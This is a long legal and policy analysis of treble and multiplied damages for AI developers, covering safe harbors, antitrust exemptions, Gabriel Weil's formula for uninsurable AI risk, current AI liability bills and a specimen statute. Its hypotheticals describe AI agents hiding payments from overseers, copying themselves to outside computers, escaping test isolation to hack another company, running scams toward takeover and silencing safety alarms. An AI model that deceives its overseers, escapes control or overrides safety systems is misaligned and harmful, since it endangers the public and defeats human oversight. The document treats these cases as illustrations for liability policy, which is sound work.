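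Victims seem to have benefited. Plaintiffs' lawyers called the applicant's help greatly valuable in 12 of 17 cases, and they believed it had raised settlements with other defendants in six of the 14 cases that had such settlements. An insider's account is especially useful at the start of a case, because since 2007 plaintiffs have needed more detailed facts to keep a judge from dismissing their case.

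### How much help is enough?

To earn the discount, an applicant must give the victims "satisfactory cooperation." It has to tell them everything relevant that it knows, hand over documents and try to make witnesses available. The law does not specify when this must begin or how much cooperation is enough. A judge decides, but most cases settle first, so later applicants have few rulings to guide them.

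Some applicants therefore wait to see whether the judge will dismiss the lawsuit before giving the plaintiffs any evidence. This makes sense for the applicant, but it withholds help when the plaintiffs need it most. Applicants have complaints too. Seven of the 11 defense lawyers GAO interviewed worried about how long their clients would have to keep cooperating, and plaintiffs often sue over more products or a longer period than the company confessed to.

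In 2010 Congress told judges to consider whether an applicant's cooperation was timely. In 2013 a federal judge in California refused the discount in a case about replacement car lights because the applicant had cooperated too late. The ruling showed that courts could enforce the condition, and that a company could therefore confess and still face treble damages. Congress made ACPERA permanent in 2020 without defining "satisfactory cooperation." Lawyers on both sides have sometimes settled the question by signing detailed agreements about what the applicant will provide and when.

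An AI statute could set the terms for a lower multiple in advance. It might require the developer to report an incident within 72 hours, preserve the model and its logs, and give injured people the relevant records within 30 days of a request. The developer could also ask a judge for an early ruling on whether it had done enough to qualify.

But the discount would still have to be worth more to the developer than staying silent. By the same arithmetic as for cartels, a developer with only a one-in-four chance of having to pay would keep quiet unless concealing an incident carried a multiple above four or a separate penalty. Employees can also raise those odds by reporting incidents. All 16 experts who gave GAO an opinion on protecting cartel whistleblowers from retaliation favored it, and Congress added that protection in December 2020.

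### Immunity in Illinois, evidence in California

Some AI proposals offer developers far more than a lower multiple. Illinois Senate Bill 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026, would excuse developers of frontier models from liability for "critical harms" unless the developers caused them intentionally or recklessly. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) defines a critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model must have contributed to the harm either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

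In return, the developer would publish a safety protocol, follow it before release, and publish a report summarizing its tests. The protocol must summarize the developer's tests, risk thresholds and security at a high level, but the bill sets no level of safety that the model must reach. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the European Union's requirements or by signing an agreement that lets a federal agency evaluate its models, even if the models did poorly.

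The threshold would produce strange results. A developer whose negligence allowed a model to do $900 million of property damage could owe all of it, but would owe nothing if the damage reached $1.1 billion and the other conditions applied. This is nearly the reverse of Weil's proposal, which would charge developers more because a catastrophe is possible.

California considered a softer form of protection. The law firm Pillsbury described an earlier version of Senate Bill 813 that gave certified developers an affirmative defense, which could defeat some civil claims against them. The version Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, does not include that defense. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 2028 to set criteria for approving independent organizations that audit AI, but developers do not have to hire one. If someone later sues over harm from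 an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

This gives a careful developer something to show a jury without reducing anyone's compensation. It is a weak reward, though, because a developer could probably have shown the jury a good audit anyway. The wording is also loose, since it makes the performance of an audit relevant whether or not the developer passed. The audits it defines examine the controls and processes needed to comply with state law, so a company could have all of these in order and still have a dangerous model.

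### Paying for paperwork or for safety

Weil and Arnold (2025), in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, called safe harbors that limit ordinary tort liability "a risky bet" under uncertainty. A reduced multiple is less risky because the developer still has to pay for the harm it causes.

Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance each year of causing $1.2 billion in critical harm, and a $10 million safety program would cut that to 0.5 percent. The program reduces expected harm by $18 million, so it is worth having. Assume that publishing documents costs almost nothing, that the developer is not reckless, and that it can pay any award. Its expected annual costs are:

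| Rule | Documents only | Documents and safety program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immunity for publishing documents | nothing | $10 million |
| Single damages for publishing documents | $24 million | $16 million |
| Single damages only with a verified program, otherwise treble | $72 million | $16 million |
| Treble damages for everyone | $72 million | $28 million |

The developer skips the program only if it has immunity. If it can earn a discount through paperwork alone, it still has a reason to be careful because it expects to pay for accidents. But that discount would reduce treble damages to single damages for every company that can write a report, so the multiplier would have little effect.

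Tying the discount to a verified program gives the strongest incentive, which may be too strong. Here verification is worth $56 million a year to the developer, more than three times the reduction in expected harm, so the developer would have good reason to look for a lenient evaluator. SB 813 would help, because an approved organization may charge a market rate but cannot make its fee depend on the result. The evaluator should also test the version that the developer releases and choose at least some of the tests itself. The SAFETY Act is a useful precedent for checking whether a product works before protecting its seller, but a bomb scanner is much easier to test than a general-purpose model.

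None of this helps much with a developer that cannot pay. The company in the example has only $300 million to lose, so it would skip the safety program whether the multiple was one or three.

### When competitors work together on safety

AI developers also want relief from antitrust law so that they can cooperate. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow the development of its most capable models until safety research could catch up. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, he acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination would need government mediation or antitrust waivers. Companies have since asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, as Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported. Senators had already secured a narrow exemption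 in defense legislation earlier in that year's negotiations, according to Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

Companies may not need a new law for joint research. If three developers built a shared test for whether models can help design a virus, they could file a notice under the research act and limit their liability to single damages. They could also set standards through an organization that qualifies under the 2004 law, although the developers themselves would still be liable for treble damages if they used a standard to exclude a rival.

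The research act generally does not protect an agreement to slow down if it restricts members' other research, except as needed to protect the venture's confidential information. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat such an agreement as a restriction on output, like a cartel's agreement to produce less. If the court saw no purpose beyond reducing output, it could condemn the agreement without considering the safety benefits.

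Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri opposes any antitrust exemption. At a September 30 hearing, he objected that AI executives were warning about the end of the world while asking for permission to work together and help write their own regulations. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes his answer, "No to the antitrust exemption." He wants companies to pay for the damage their products do, and has since announced a liability bill with Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut.

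Antitrust officials from both parties have been skeptical too. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging," according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argued that legitimate cooperation on safety is already lawful. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed out that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that hurt competitors, as happened to Hydrolevel.

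Hawley's objection is strong against a full exemption, under which customers overcharged because of an agreement would recover nothing under antitrust law. It is weaker against detrebling, which still lets them recover their actual losses. Guidance also leaves companies at risk. The Justice Department can issue a business review letter stating that it does not plan to challenge a proposed agreement, but a private plaintiff can still sue for treble damages.

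Under a compromise based on the export law, developers could ask the Attorney General to approve, for a limited time, an agreement to delay a type of model until it passed a particular test. If the agreement did more harm to competition than expected, customers could sue for single damages, interest and an attorney's fee. The Attorney General would have to judge whether the delay was really about safety, and smaller developers should have a chance to object before the largest ones decide how quickly the whole industry may release models.

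## Can a multiplier price a catastrophe that has not happened?

A treble damages statute multiplies a loss that someone has already suffered, but Weil wants to charge an AI developer for the risk of a catastrophe that will probably never happen. The damage from a near miss is a poor measure of that risk, so a legislature that wants to charge for it needs another way to set the amount.

### Weil's calculation

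Weil sets out a formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. The extra award for one plaintiff, S, is:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected uninsurable harm from training and deploying the system, that is, the cost of each possible catastrophe multiplied by its probability. CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages, and CT is the total expected harm that the developer could pay for, so CP ÷ CT is the plaintiff's share.

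EP measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk, EP is 1. If they reduce the risk by only 10 percent, EP is 0.2. EA is the average of this figure across all payable harms.

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that pays its customers' bills. Deploying it carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe that would cost $2 trillion, so N is $200 million. Four customers each lose $5 million, which makes CT $20 million. If the formula stopped there, each customer would receive a quarter of N, or $50 million. But the agent cheated two of the customers and hid this from the people overseeing it, while the other two lost money because it misread invoices:

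| What went wrong | EP | EP ÷ EA | Extra award per customer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent hid payments from its overseers | 0.9 | 1.8 | $90 million |
| Agent misread invoices | 0.1 | 0.2 | $10 million |

The four awards still add up to $200 million. Most of the money goes to the victims of deception, because a developer that learned to prevent deception would also make a catastrophe less likely.

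To estimate N, Weil would have experts list the ways the system could cause a catastrophe. For each, they would estimate the chance that the system was capable of it and the chance that a capable system would do it. The sum is only a minimum, since the experts may have missed something. They can use the accident to decide which dangers to study, but they may not raise their estimates because it happened. N is what a reasonable person with the developer's information would have estimated when the developer trained or deployed the system. Weil accepts that there may be no single correct figure and would let the jury choose one from a reasonable range.

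That range could be very wide. American regulators value a life at about $10 million. If a court applied that figure to eight billion people, a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction would represent $80 billion in expected harm, and a one-in-ten-million chance would represent $8 billion. Probably no test of an AI model could distinguish those two probabilities.

In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil describes a gap in wrongful death law. In almost every state, relatives can sue for what they lost and the estate can sue for what the victim suffered before dying, but nobody can sue for the value of the victim's life to the victim. Taken literally, the law would award no damages for a quick and painless extinction. Weil doubts that a court would go that far, but a statute should specify how to value lives.

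It should also define how large a loss must be to count as uninsurable. Weil's paper used $1 trillion, although he told AXRP that insurance policies tend to top out around $10 billion. He suggested starting with a low threshold and raising it for any developer that showed it had more coverage. With a $1 trillion threshold, a possible $100 billion disaster would not count toward N, because compensatory damages are assumed to cover it. Most developers could not pay that much, so they would have too little reason to prevent such a disaster.

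### Why a fixed multiple fails

Suppose N is $50 million and the system causes only one incident, which therefore carries the whole charge. The right total depends on the loss as follows:

| Proven loss | Treble damages | Loss plus $50 million | Multiple needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nothing | nothing | $50 million | none would work |
| $200,000 | $600,000 | $50.2 million | 251 |
| $5 million | $15 million | $55 million | 11 |
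| $500 million | $1.5 billion | $550 million | 1.1 |

Trebling adds only $400,000 to the $200,000 loss but $1 billion to the $500 million loss, although the uninsurable danger is the same in both cases. A different fixed multiple has the same problem. A multiple of 11 is right for the $5 million loss, but it would bring damages for the $500 million loss to $5.5 billion.

Like a multiplier, Weil's formula produces no damages when nobody has lost anything, because it divides N among people who have suffered compensable harm. If an AI system copied itself to an outside computer and did nothing else before somebody noticed, it might have injured nobody, yet this could be the most alarming incident of the year.

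### A break-in during a test

Suppose a large developer is testing how well its AI agents can hack. The agents are supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet, but hundreds of them find a way to communicate and together break into another company, which hosts AI models and data.

The hosting company could most easily prove what it spent investigating the break-in, repairing its systems and replacing stolen passwords, plus any business it lost. If these losses came to $3 million, treble damages would be $9 million, which is trivial for a developer worth hundreds of billions.

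The wider danger is much harder to value. Hundreds of agents cooperated to attack an outside company, so the plaintiff's expert could argue that the developer's controls might have failed in far worse ways. The developer's expert might point to logs suggesting that the agents were only trying to find out how the test was scored. Agents with such a narrow aim might have stopped there. Weil allows that a developer might owe little if it could show that, before the accident, it had good reason to be confident that its system's goals were narrow, but he doubts that many developers could show this. Two honest experts could read the same logs and give values of N that differed by a factor of a thousand.

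The example also shows the purpose of EP. Better isolation of the test agents would have protected the hosting company and reduced the risk of a worse escape, whereas blocking the agents' access to that one company would have prevented only this loss. A statute that applied only to harm from released models would not cover the break-in, because it happened during a test.

### Other ways to set the sum

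A legislature could keep a multiplier but grade it by how alarming the incident was. It might treble the loss in an ordinary case, multiply it by 10 if the system deceived its overseers, and by 50 if it also resisted being shut down. Hanson has proposed a multiplier of this kind. Weil told AXRP that he sees the value of a formula that limits juries' discretion, but he finds Hanson's version arbitrary because it gives every warning sign the same weight. Juries would also keep much of their discretion, because some signs, such as whether a system was improving itself, are matters of degree. A graded multiplier still depends on the size of the loss. With a multiplier of 50, a $200,000 loss would cost the developer $10 million, and a $500 million loss $25 billion.

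Another option is a fixed risk charge that the court adds to the proven loss. The statute would list dangerous events and set a sum for each, such as $50 million if a system escapes its developer's control. Unlike a penalty for each violation, the charge would depend on the danger of the event, not on the number of users or answers. It would apply even if nobody lost money, as long as the statute let a state attorney general or someone else collect it. The jury would only have to decide whether the event happened. However, the developer of a weak model would owe the same charge as the developer of a very powerful one, and the list would need frequent updates.

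The legislature could instead have an agency estimate N for each model before release. If an incident followed, the court would use the agency's figure as the base for the extra award. Developers and insurers would know the figure in advance, and juries would not reach widely different estimates for the same model. But the agency would have to make its estimate before anyone had seen the system fail, and would depend on the developer for much of its information. Weil prefers to wait until a system fails, because the way it fails is evidence of how dangerous it was to deploy.

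If an agency could estimate N well, it would have little reason to wait for an accident before charging the developer. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout proposes that developers pay the government a fee for each large training run and that the government cover uninsurable disasters. An agency would estimate how bad each kind of disaster would be. The probabilities would come from a regular survey of experts, most of them independent of the developers.

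The survey would encourage honest answers with a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert would give an estimate and predict what the other experts will say, and would earn more if their estimate proved more common than the group predicted. An expert who expects most of the others to be honest does best by being honest too. Developers would take part, but the government could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee.

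Trout thinks existing government programs price risk too crudely. The fee for nuclear indemnity was the plant's maximum power output multiplied by a fixed number, so an operator could reduce it only by designing a smaller plant. Treble damages for AI would have a similar fault, since a developer could reduce the extra award by reducing the provable loss without reducing the larger danger.

Weil is skeptical of charging for AI risk in advance. He told AXRP that a carbon tax works because every ton of carbon dioxide does about the same harm, but two AI models of the same size can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. His objection has some merit here because Trout would base his fee on the computing power used in training, adjusted for how efficiently the developer used it. The survey would help only if experts could tell a careful developer's model from a careless one's.

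The fixed charge looks most practical for a first statute. It is cruder than Weil's formula, but the formula's precision is mostly illusory if nobody can estimate N to within a factor of ten.

### Trout's objections to the formula

Besides calling the award unprecedented, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* raises three practical objections to Weil's plan: small harms linked to uninsurable risks may be hard to find, courts' estimates will be erratic, and the awards will give developers a noisy signal about what to fix. Weil's main arguments on these points come from other discussions, but they partly answer Trout.

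Weil says the plan can work even if suitable cases are rare, as long as a dangerous system would very probably cause a compensable accident before it caused a catastrophe. If developers expect to pay for such accidents, they may be careful enough to prevent them all. Besides the clinical trial, he imagines a system that runs online scams to gather resources for a takeover and is shut down partway through.

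Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, worried that a very capable system might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil conceded that some dangers may come without warning incidents and would need other policies. His insurance requirement would help with such dangers, because a developer that expected no warning incidents would still have to satisfy a cautious insurer before releasing a model.

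Weil argues that juries' estimates don't have to be precise. As long as they are not biased in one direction, a developer will expect to pay roughly the right amount on average. Weil also points out that every policy on AI risk depends on some estimate of the size of the risk, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed.

The argument about averages fails when the developer can't pay the larger awards. Suppose the correct award is $10 billion, and juries are equally likely to choose $1 billion or $19 billion. A developer with $10 billion in assets would pay either $1 billion or all $10 billion, which averages $5.5 billion. Even unbiased errors would therefore cut its expected payment almost in half.

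The same limit applies to the most dangerous systems. A 10 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe makes N $100 billion, which would bankrupt most developers, and Weil acknowledges that an award can become uncollectable when the risk is high enough. Ramakrishnan warns that a developer awaiting judgment for more harm than it can pay for has little left to lose, so it may gamble on another risky model that could earn enough to save the company. A very large award for a near miss could have the same effect and encourage the behavior it was meant to punish.

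Trout objects that noisy signals might make good lawyers a safer investment for developers than safety work. Weil's best answer is that a legislature could write a formula into the statute, leaving juries to estimate a few simple inputs. But he told AXRP that he doesn't think anyone has a good enough formula yet. Trout's argument is stronger because developers would learn every year from the questions in his survey which risks affected their fees. A jury verdict would arrive long after the accident and might not identify the precaution that would have reduced the damages.

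### Preventing the warning but not the catastrophe

A developer could also avoid the extra award by preventing small accidents without reducing the risk of a large one. Weil acknowledged this problem in a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of the proposal.

How serious the problem is depends on how his formula measures CT. He defines CT as the payable harm that the developer's conduct was expected to cause, but he would estimate it from the harm the system actually did. If a near miss was unlikely, the expected harm and the actual harm are very different.

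Suppose N is $2 billion and there is a 30 percent chance of one near miss. For $50 million, the developer can add a filter that blocks small, visible misbehavior and cuts that chance to 3 percent, but does nothing about the catastrophe. For $300 million, it can do safety research that halves N. The last two columns add the developer's spending to the extra award it expects to pay:

| Developer's choice | Chance of a near miss | Total cost if CT is actual harm | Total cost if CT is expected harm |
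| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 30% | $600 million | $2 billion |
| Filter | 3% | $110 million | $2.05 billion |
| Safety research | 30% | $600 million | $1.3 billion |

If the court uses actual harm, a near miss costs the developer only N, so making near misses rare is cheap and very profitable. The developer buys the filter and leaves the danger unchanged. If the court uses expected harm, the award grows as near misses become rarer, just as it does when harm is divided by the chance of paying. The filter then saves the developer nothing, and the research is clearly worth its cost. But a developer with the filter would owe about $67 billion if a near miss occurred ($2 billion divided by 3 percent). Few developers could pay that, so the award would deter less than the table suggests.

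Weil responds by giving heavy weight to EP, so that developers pay most for accidents whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. This helps if the filter works on only some kinds of near miss, because the formula then shifts damages toward those that only real safety work can prevent. But if the filter works equally well on all of them, every incident would have the same weight, because EP is divided by the average, and the developer would still buy the filter.

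A duty to report incidents would not solve the problem either, because a developer that has filtered out the small accidents has nothing to report. Evaluators would have to test the model with the filter switched off.

### Would the Constitution allow it?

Due process limits how far punitive damages can exceed compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court overturned a $145 million punitive award in a case with $1 million in compensatory damages, and said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional. Under Weil's plan, the extra award would be 250 times a $200,000 loss in the earlier table, and 200 times the losses in the clinical trial. The Court did uphold $10 million in punitive damages on a $19,000 loss in *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim far more. But in *Philip Morris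 v. Williams* (2007), it held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit. Nearly all of N is danger to such people, so that rule may be a bigger obstacle than the ratio.

Weil told AXRP that a statute might solve much of the problem by warning developers in advance, since fair notice is one of the Court's main concerns. Judges have also traditionally given legislatures more freedom than juries to set damages. In *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway v. Williams* (1919), the Court upheld awards of $75 each, under an Arkansas statute, to two passengers whom a railroad had overcharged by 66 cents, even though each award was more than 100 times the loss. A published charge of $50 million for a defined event would have a fair chance of being upheld too. A statute that required the jury to estimate N would be much more vulnerable,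 because the developer would not know the amount until the verdict.

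## What do AI bills provide now, and what would a multiplier clause have to say?

The main AI liability proposals in Washington would make ordinary damages easier to win. None is known to multiply those damages because an incident revealed a risk of catastrophe. A legislature that wanted such a rule would have to draw on older multiple-damages statutes, and its choice of wording could more than double what a company owes or cut it by two-thirds.

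### Five liability proposals

The Trump administration would rather rely on lawsuits under existing law than write new rules for AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that legal experts doubt existing law is enough, partly because the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent. Weil warned in the same article that an AI agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, yet no one would be liable under current law. Congress had passed no statute on liability for AI agents by November 9, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026).

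| Proposal | Status | When a company is liable | Remedies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI LEAD Act | Senate bill introduced September 29, 2025 | careless design or warnings, a broken warranty, or a dangerous defect | damages and attorney's fees, plus civil penalties in federal suits |
| Blackburn's draft | discussion draft released March 18, 2026 | carelessness, a broken warranty, or strict liability | damages for physical, financial and psychological harm |
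| AI Agent Accountability Act | announced October 1, 2026 | a company knowingly runs an agent that recklessly does hacking damage, or a developer with reason to know of its agent's hacking abilities lacks reasonable safeguards | civil and criminal liability, and orders to stop |
| CLAIM Act | House draft released October 7, 2026 | the system causes harm, even if the developer took reasonable care | damages |
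| ARCH Act | model bill for state legislatures | a frontier model causes a catastrophe | damages, plus civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation |

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products. It covers physical injury, financial loss, damaged reputations and emotional distress, which is much broader than the "business or property" clause in antitrust law. It would also treat a system that broke a safety law as defective, but only for the risks that law was meant to reduce. This limit resembles the *Brunswick* rule and would be sensible for a multiplier too.

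The bill's rule for shared fault is badly drafted. It makes the developer and the deployer "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct." "Jointly and severally" suggests that either company can owe the whole amount, but the rest of the phrase suggests that each owes only its own part. Under treble damages, a company with 10 percent of the fault could owe 30 percent of the loss or 300 percent, depending on how a court reads that sentence.

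The bill also makes a deployer liable for the developer's fault if the developer is insolvent. The deployer can then seek repayment, but an insolvent developer can rarely repay much. With a multiplier, a small clinic could owe three times its patients' losses because its supplier had gone bankrupt.

If Congress added a multiplier to this bill, it would also have to change the effective date. The bill applies to any suit filed after enactment, even if the harm occurred earlier, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* warns that this could be unfair and raise due process problems. A multiplier would make those problems worse, given what the Supreme Court wrote about retroactive punishment in *Landgraf*.

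Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft has similar liability rules, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026). She had not formally introduced it when the firm wrote in March. Both proposals would void contract terms that unreasonably limit liability. Such terms already matter, because one large AI provider now tells business customers that they are "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, as Dickinson Wright reports.

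The two October proposals deal with the problem of intent differently. The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, would extend parts of the hacking law to AI agents. According to MeriTalk, a developer would be liable if it knew or had reason to know what its agent could do and failed to install reasonable safeguards, and a company that knowingly ran an agent would be liable if the agent recklessly caused damage. It isn't obvious how a court would decide whether software was reckless. But a developer would have less to gain from avoiding tests under the "reason to know" standard than under a rule that required actual knowledge.

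Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act avoids the question by holding developers responsible however much care they took. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue. That would help people who never agreed to any developer's terms, such as the neighbors of a factory run by an AI agent. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a separate framework for "catastrophic" AI risks on the same day.

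### The ARCH Act's threshold

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter rules on AI, wrote the model bill closest to Weil's concerns. The bill, set out in Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Every developer that trained or materially improved the model could owe the full damages and then seek contribution from the others according to how much each helped cause the harm. Deployers would owe nothing under the Act unless a frontier developer controlled them, and no contract could require them to reimburse a frontier developer.

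The Act applies only if AI causes at least 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage over a year, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It would therefore not cover most near misses, and would apply mainly when the developer was least able to pay. A multiplier clause for near misses would need to apply thresholds like these to potential rather than actual harm.

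The threshold also creates an odd boundary. If an accident killed 99 people and none of the other conditions applied, the victims' families would have to rely on existing law, but one more death would give all of them a strict liability claim. The Institute's companion model bill would fill some of this gap by treating frontier models as products under ordinary state liability law, with joint and several liability (Future of Life Institute, 2026).

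The Act doesn't define what counts as one violation, so its penalty clause has the problem described in the False Claims Act section. If one faulty model damaged 300 businesses, the maximum penalty could be $5 million or $1.5 billion, depending on whether that counts as one violation or 300. Penalties for disrupting critical infrastructure have no maximum.

### AI bills that do multiply

The clearest examples of multipliers in AI bills are in New York's A9396 and North Carolina's H970, which would multiply damages in algorithmic pricing cases. A customer's loss in these cases is usually an overcharge. The bills are closely related to antitrust law and do not address accidents.

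A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would create a federal claim for the misuse of personal data, according to *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech*, from Hawley's office. The bill may let people recover treble profits, but this needs checking against its text. WTFVote's *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* (2025) lists the bill's last action as referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee. A multiple of profits could suit data misuse, since people often can't show what they lost when a company used their data.

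Another kind of multiplier is double back pay for whistleblowers, which the False Claims Act already gives to employees who lose their jobs for reporting fraud. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released in June, would also forbid retaliation against whistleblowers at AI companies, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Trahan's office. Double back pay would fit that provision well, but its size would depend on the employee's salary, so an engineer who reported a slightly misleading chart could receive as much as one who reported a model capable of designing a virus.

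The same draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but would preserve general laws and state authority over what happens once a model is deployed, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. A state multiplier triggered by a skipped test during training would therefore be vulnerable, and would have a better chance of surviving if it were triggered by releasing an untested model to the public.

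None of these proposals is known to include a multiplier for catastrophic risk, although a less prominent state bill could contain one. Some would do nearly the opposite. Illinois's SB 3444, for example, would excuse some developers from liability for the largest harms.

### A specimen clause

The following clause is an illustration, and no legislator has proposed it. It would depend on other sections of the statute that require developers to test their models and fix serious faults, and deployers to act on safety warnings.

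> (a) A developer or deployer is liable under this section if it breached a safety duty in this Act and the breach helped cause the plaintiff's loss. Another person's foreseeable misuse of the system is not a defense.
>
> (b) The court shall determine the plaintiff's compensatory damages, including damages for injury or death.
>
> (c) The court shall award three times those damages, subject to subsections (f), (g) and (j).
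>
> (d) The plaintiff need not prove what the company knew or intended.
>
> (e) A person may sue for a physical injury or for damage to the person's own property or computer systems. An estate may sue for a death, and the attorney general may sue on behalf of residents.
>
> (f) Companies that caused the same loss are jointly and severally liable for the original loss, with a right of contribution. Each owes the rest of the award only in proportion to its fault, unless it is a developer that supplied a company it knew to be unsafe. A developer may not pass its liability to a deployer by contract.
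>
> (g) If a company settles, the court shall reduce the award by the settlement amount or that company's share of the award, whichever is greater.
>
> (h) The award is remedial. It is not punitive damages for purposes of any state cap, rule on survival of claims, or contract. The court shall not add prejudgment interest.
>
> (i) Insurance may cover the whole award, and any policy this Act requires must cover it. If the company acted deliberately, the insurer shall pay the plaintiff and may recover the money from the company.
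>
> (j) A company owes only single damages if it reported the fault within 72 hours of discovering it and before learning of any investigation, preserved the model and its logs, and gave injured people the relevant records within 30 days of a request. It remains jointly liable for the original loss.
>
> (k) The amount above the original loss counts toward any punitive damages the company owes for the same conduct.

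Each subsection has at least one plausible alternative:

| Choice | Statute it follows | Reason | Alternative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (a) Trigger | Clayton Act, where a violation is enough | A missing test is easier to prove than a near miss. | Proof that the incident could have become a catastrophe |
| (b) Base | Patent Act, which multiplies the damages found | A safety law should multiply the harm from injuries as well as lost money. | Business and property losses only, as in RICO |
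| (c) Number | Clayton Act | A fixed number is easy for insurers to price, even if nobody can show that three is correct. | Two to three, as in Massachusetts, or a fixed risk charge |
| (d) State of mind | North Carolina's consumer law | A company gains nothing by avoiding knowledge. | Knowledge or recklessness, as in the False Claims Act |
| (e) Plaintiffs | Clayton Act, widened to cover injuries | Limiting suits to direct victims keeps one accident from producing thousands of trebled claims. | Anyone who foreseeably lost money |
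| (f) Contribution | Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, which mostly divides liability by fault | Victims recover their losses without making one company pay for another's punishment. | Joint liability for everything and no contribution, as in antitrust |
| (g) Settlements | The same securities law | A cheap settlement does not raise the other companies' bills. | Subtract only the payment, after trebling, as in antitrust |
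| (h) Label | Clayton Act, which courts treat as mainly remedial | The award is less likely to fall under a cap. | A punitive label, which could support a higher multiple |
| (i) Insurance | Wisconsin's dog-bite statute, as its courts applied it | Small developers could not otherwise pay. | No coverage for willful acts, as in California |
| (j) Reduced multiple | ACPERA, but with joint liability for the original loss | Reporting earns a discount without reducing the victims' compensation. | Double damages, as in the False Claims Act |
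| (k) Stacking | Adapted from Texas law, which bars collecting both | The multiplier remains a reliable minimum. | A choice between the two awards, as in North Carolina |

For the near-miss alternative in the first row, a legislature could borrow a definition from the draft bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress. The bill would let a judge halt a model that posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) observes that none of the incidents the leading labs recently disclosed had done that much harm. But several might count as near misses if judged by the harm they could have done.

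### One accident under the clause

Suppose a company called Alder trains a general-purpose model and releases it without a required test. Birch adapts the model to run refrigeration equipment and skips its own required test. Corliss uses Birch's system in a cold-storage warehouse.

Alder later discovers that its model sometimes switches off alarms that interrupt its work. Alder reports the fault the next day and publishes a warning. Birch overlooks the warning. A manager at Corliss reads it but leaves the system running. A month later the system silences a leak alarm, and ammonia escapes from the warehouse. Neighbors suffer $30 million in injuries, and food companies lose $10 million in stored goods.

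A court finds Alder and Birch each 40 percent at fault and Corliss 20 percent. Their shares of the $40 million loss are $16 million, $16 million and $8 million. Alder meets the conditions in subsection (j), so it owes only its $16 million. Birch and Corliss owe three times their shares, or $48 million and $24 million. The victims receive $88 million in total.

The table changes one rule at a time and assumes that everyone can pay. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

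| Rule | Alder owes | Birch owes | Corliss owes | Victims receive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specimen clause | 16 | 48 | 24 | 88 |
| Victims must prove a near miss, and fail | 16 | 16 | 8 | 40 |
| Only the $10 million property loss is trebled | 16 | 24 | 12 | 52 |
| Multiplier applies only to knowing or reckless companies | 16 | 16 | 24 | 56 |
| Double damages | 16 | 32 | 16 | 64 |
| $50 million risk charge, divided by fault, instead of a multiplier | 16 | 36 | 18 | 70 |
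| Reporting earns double damages instead of single | 32 | 48 | 24 | 104 |
| No discount for reporting | 48 | 48 | 24 | 120 |
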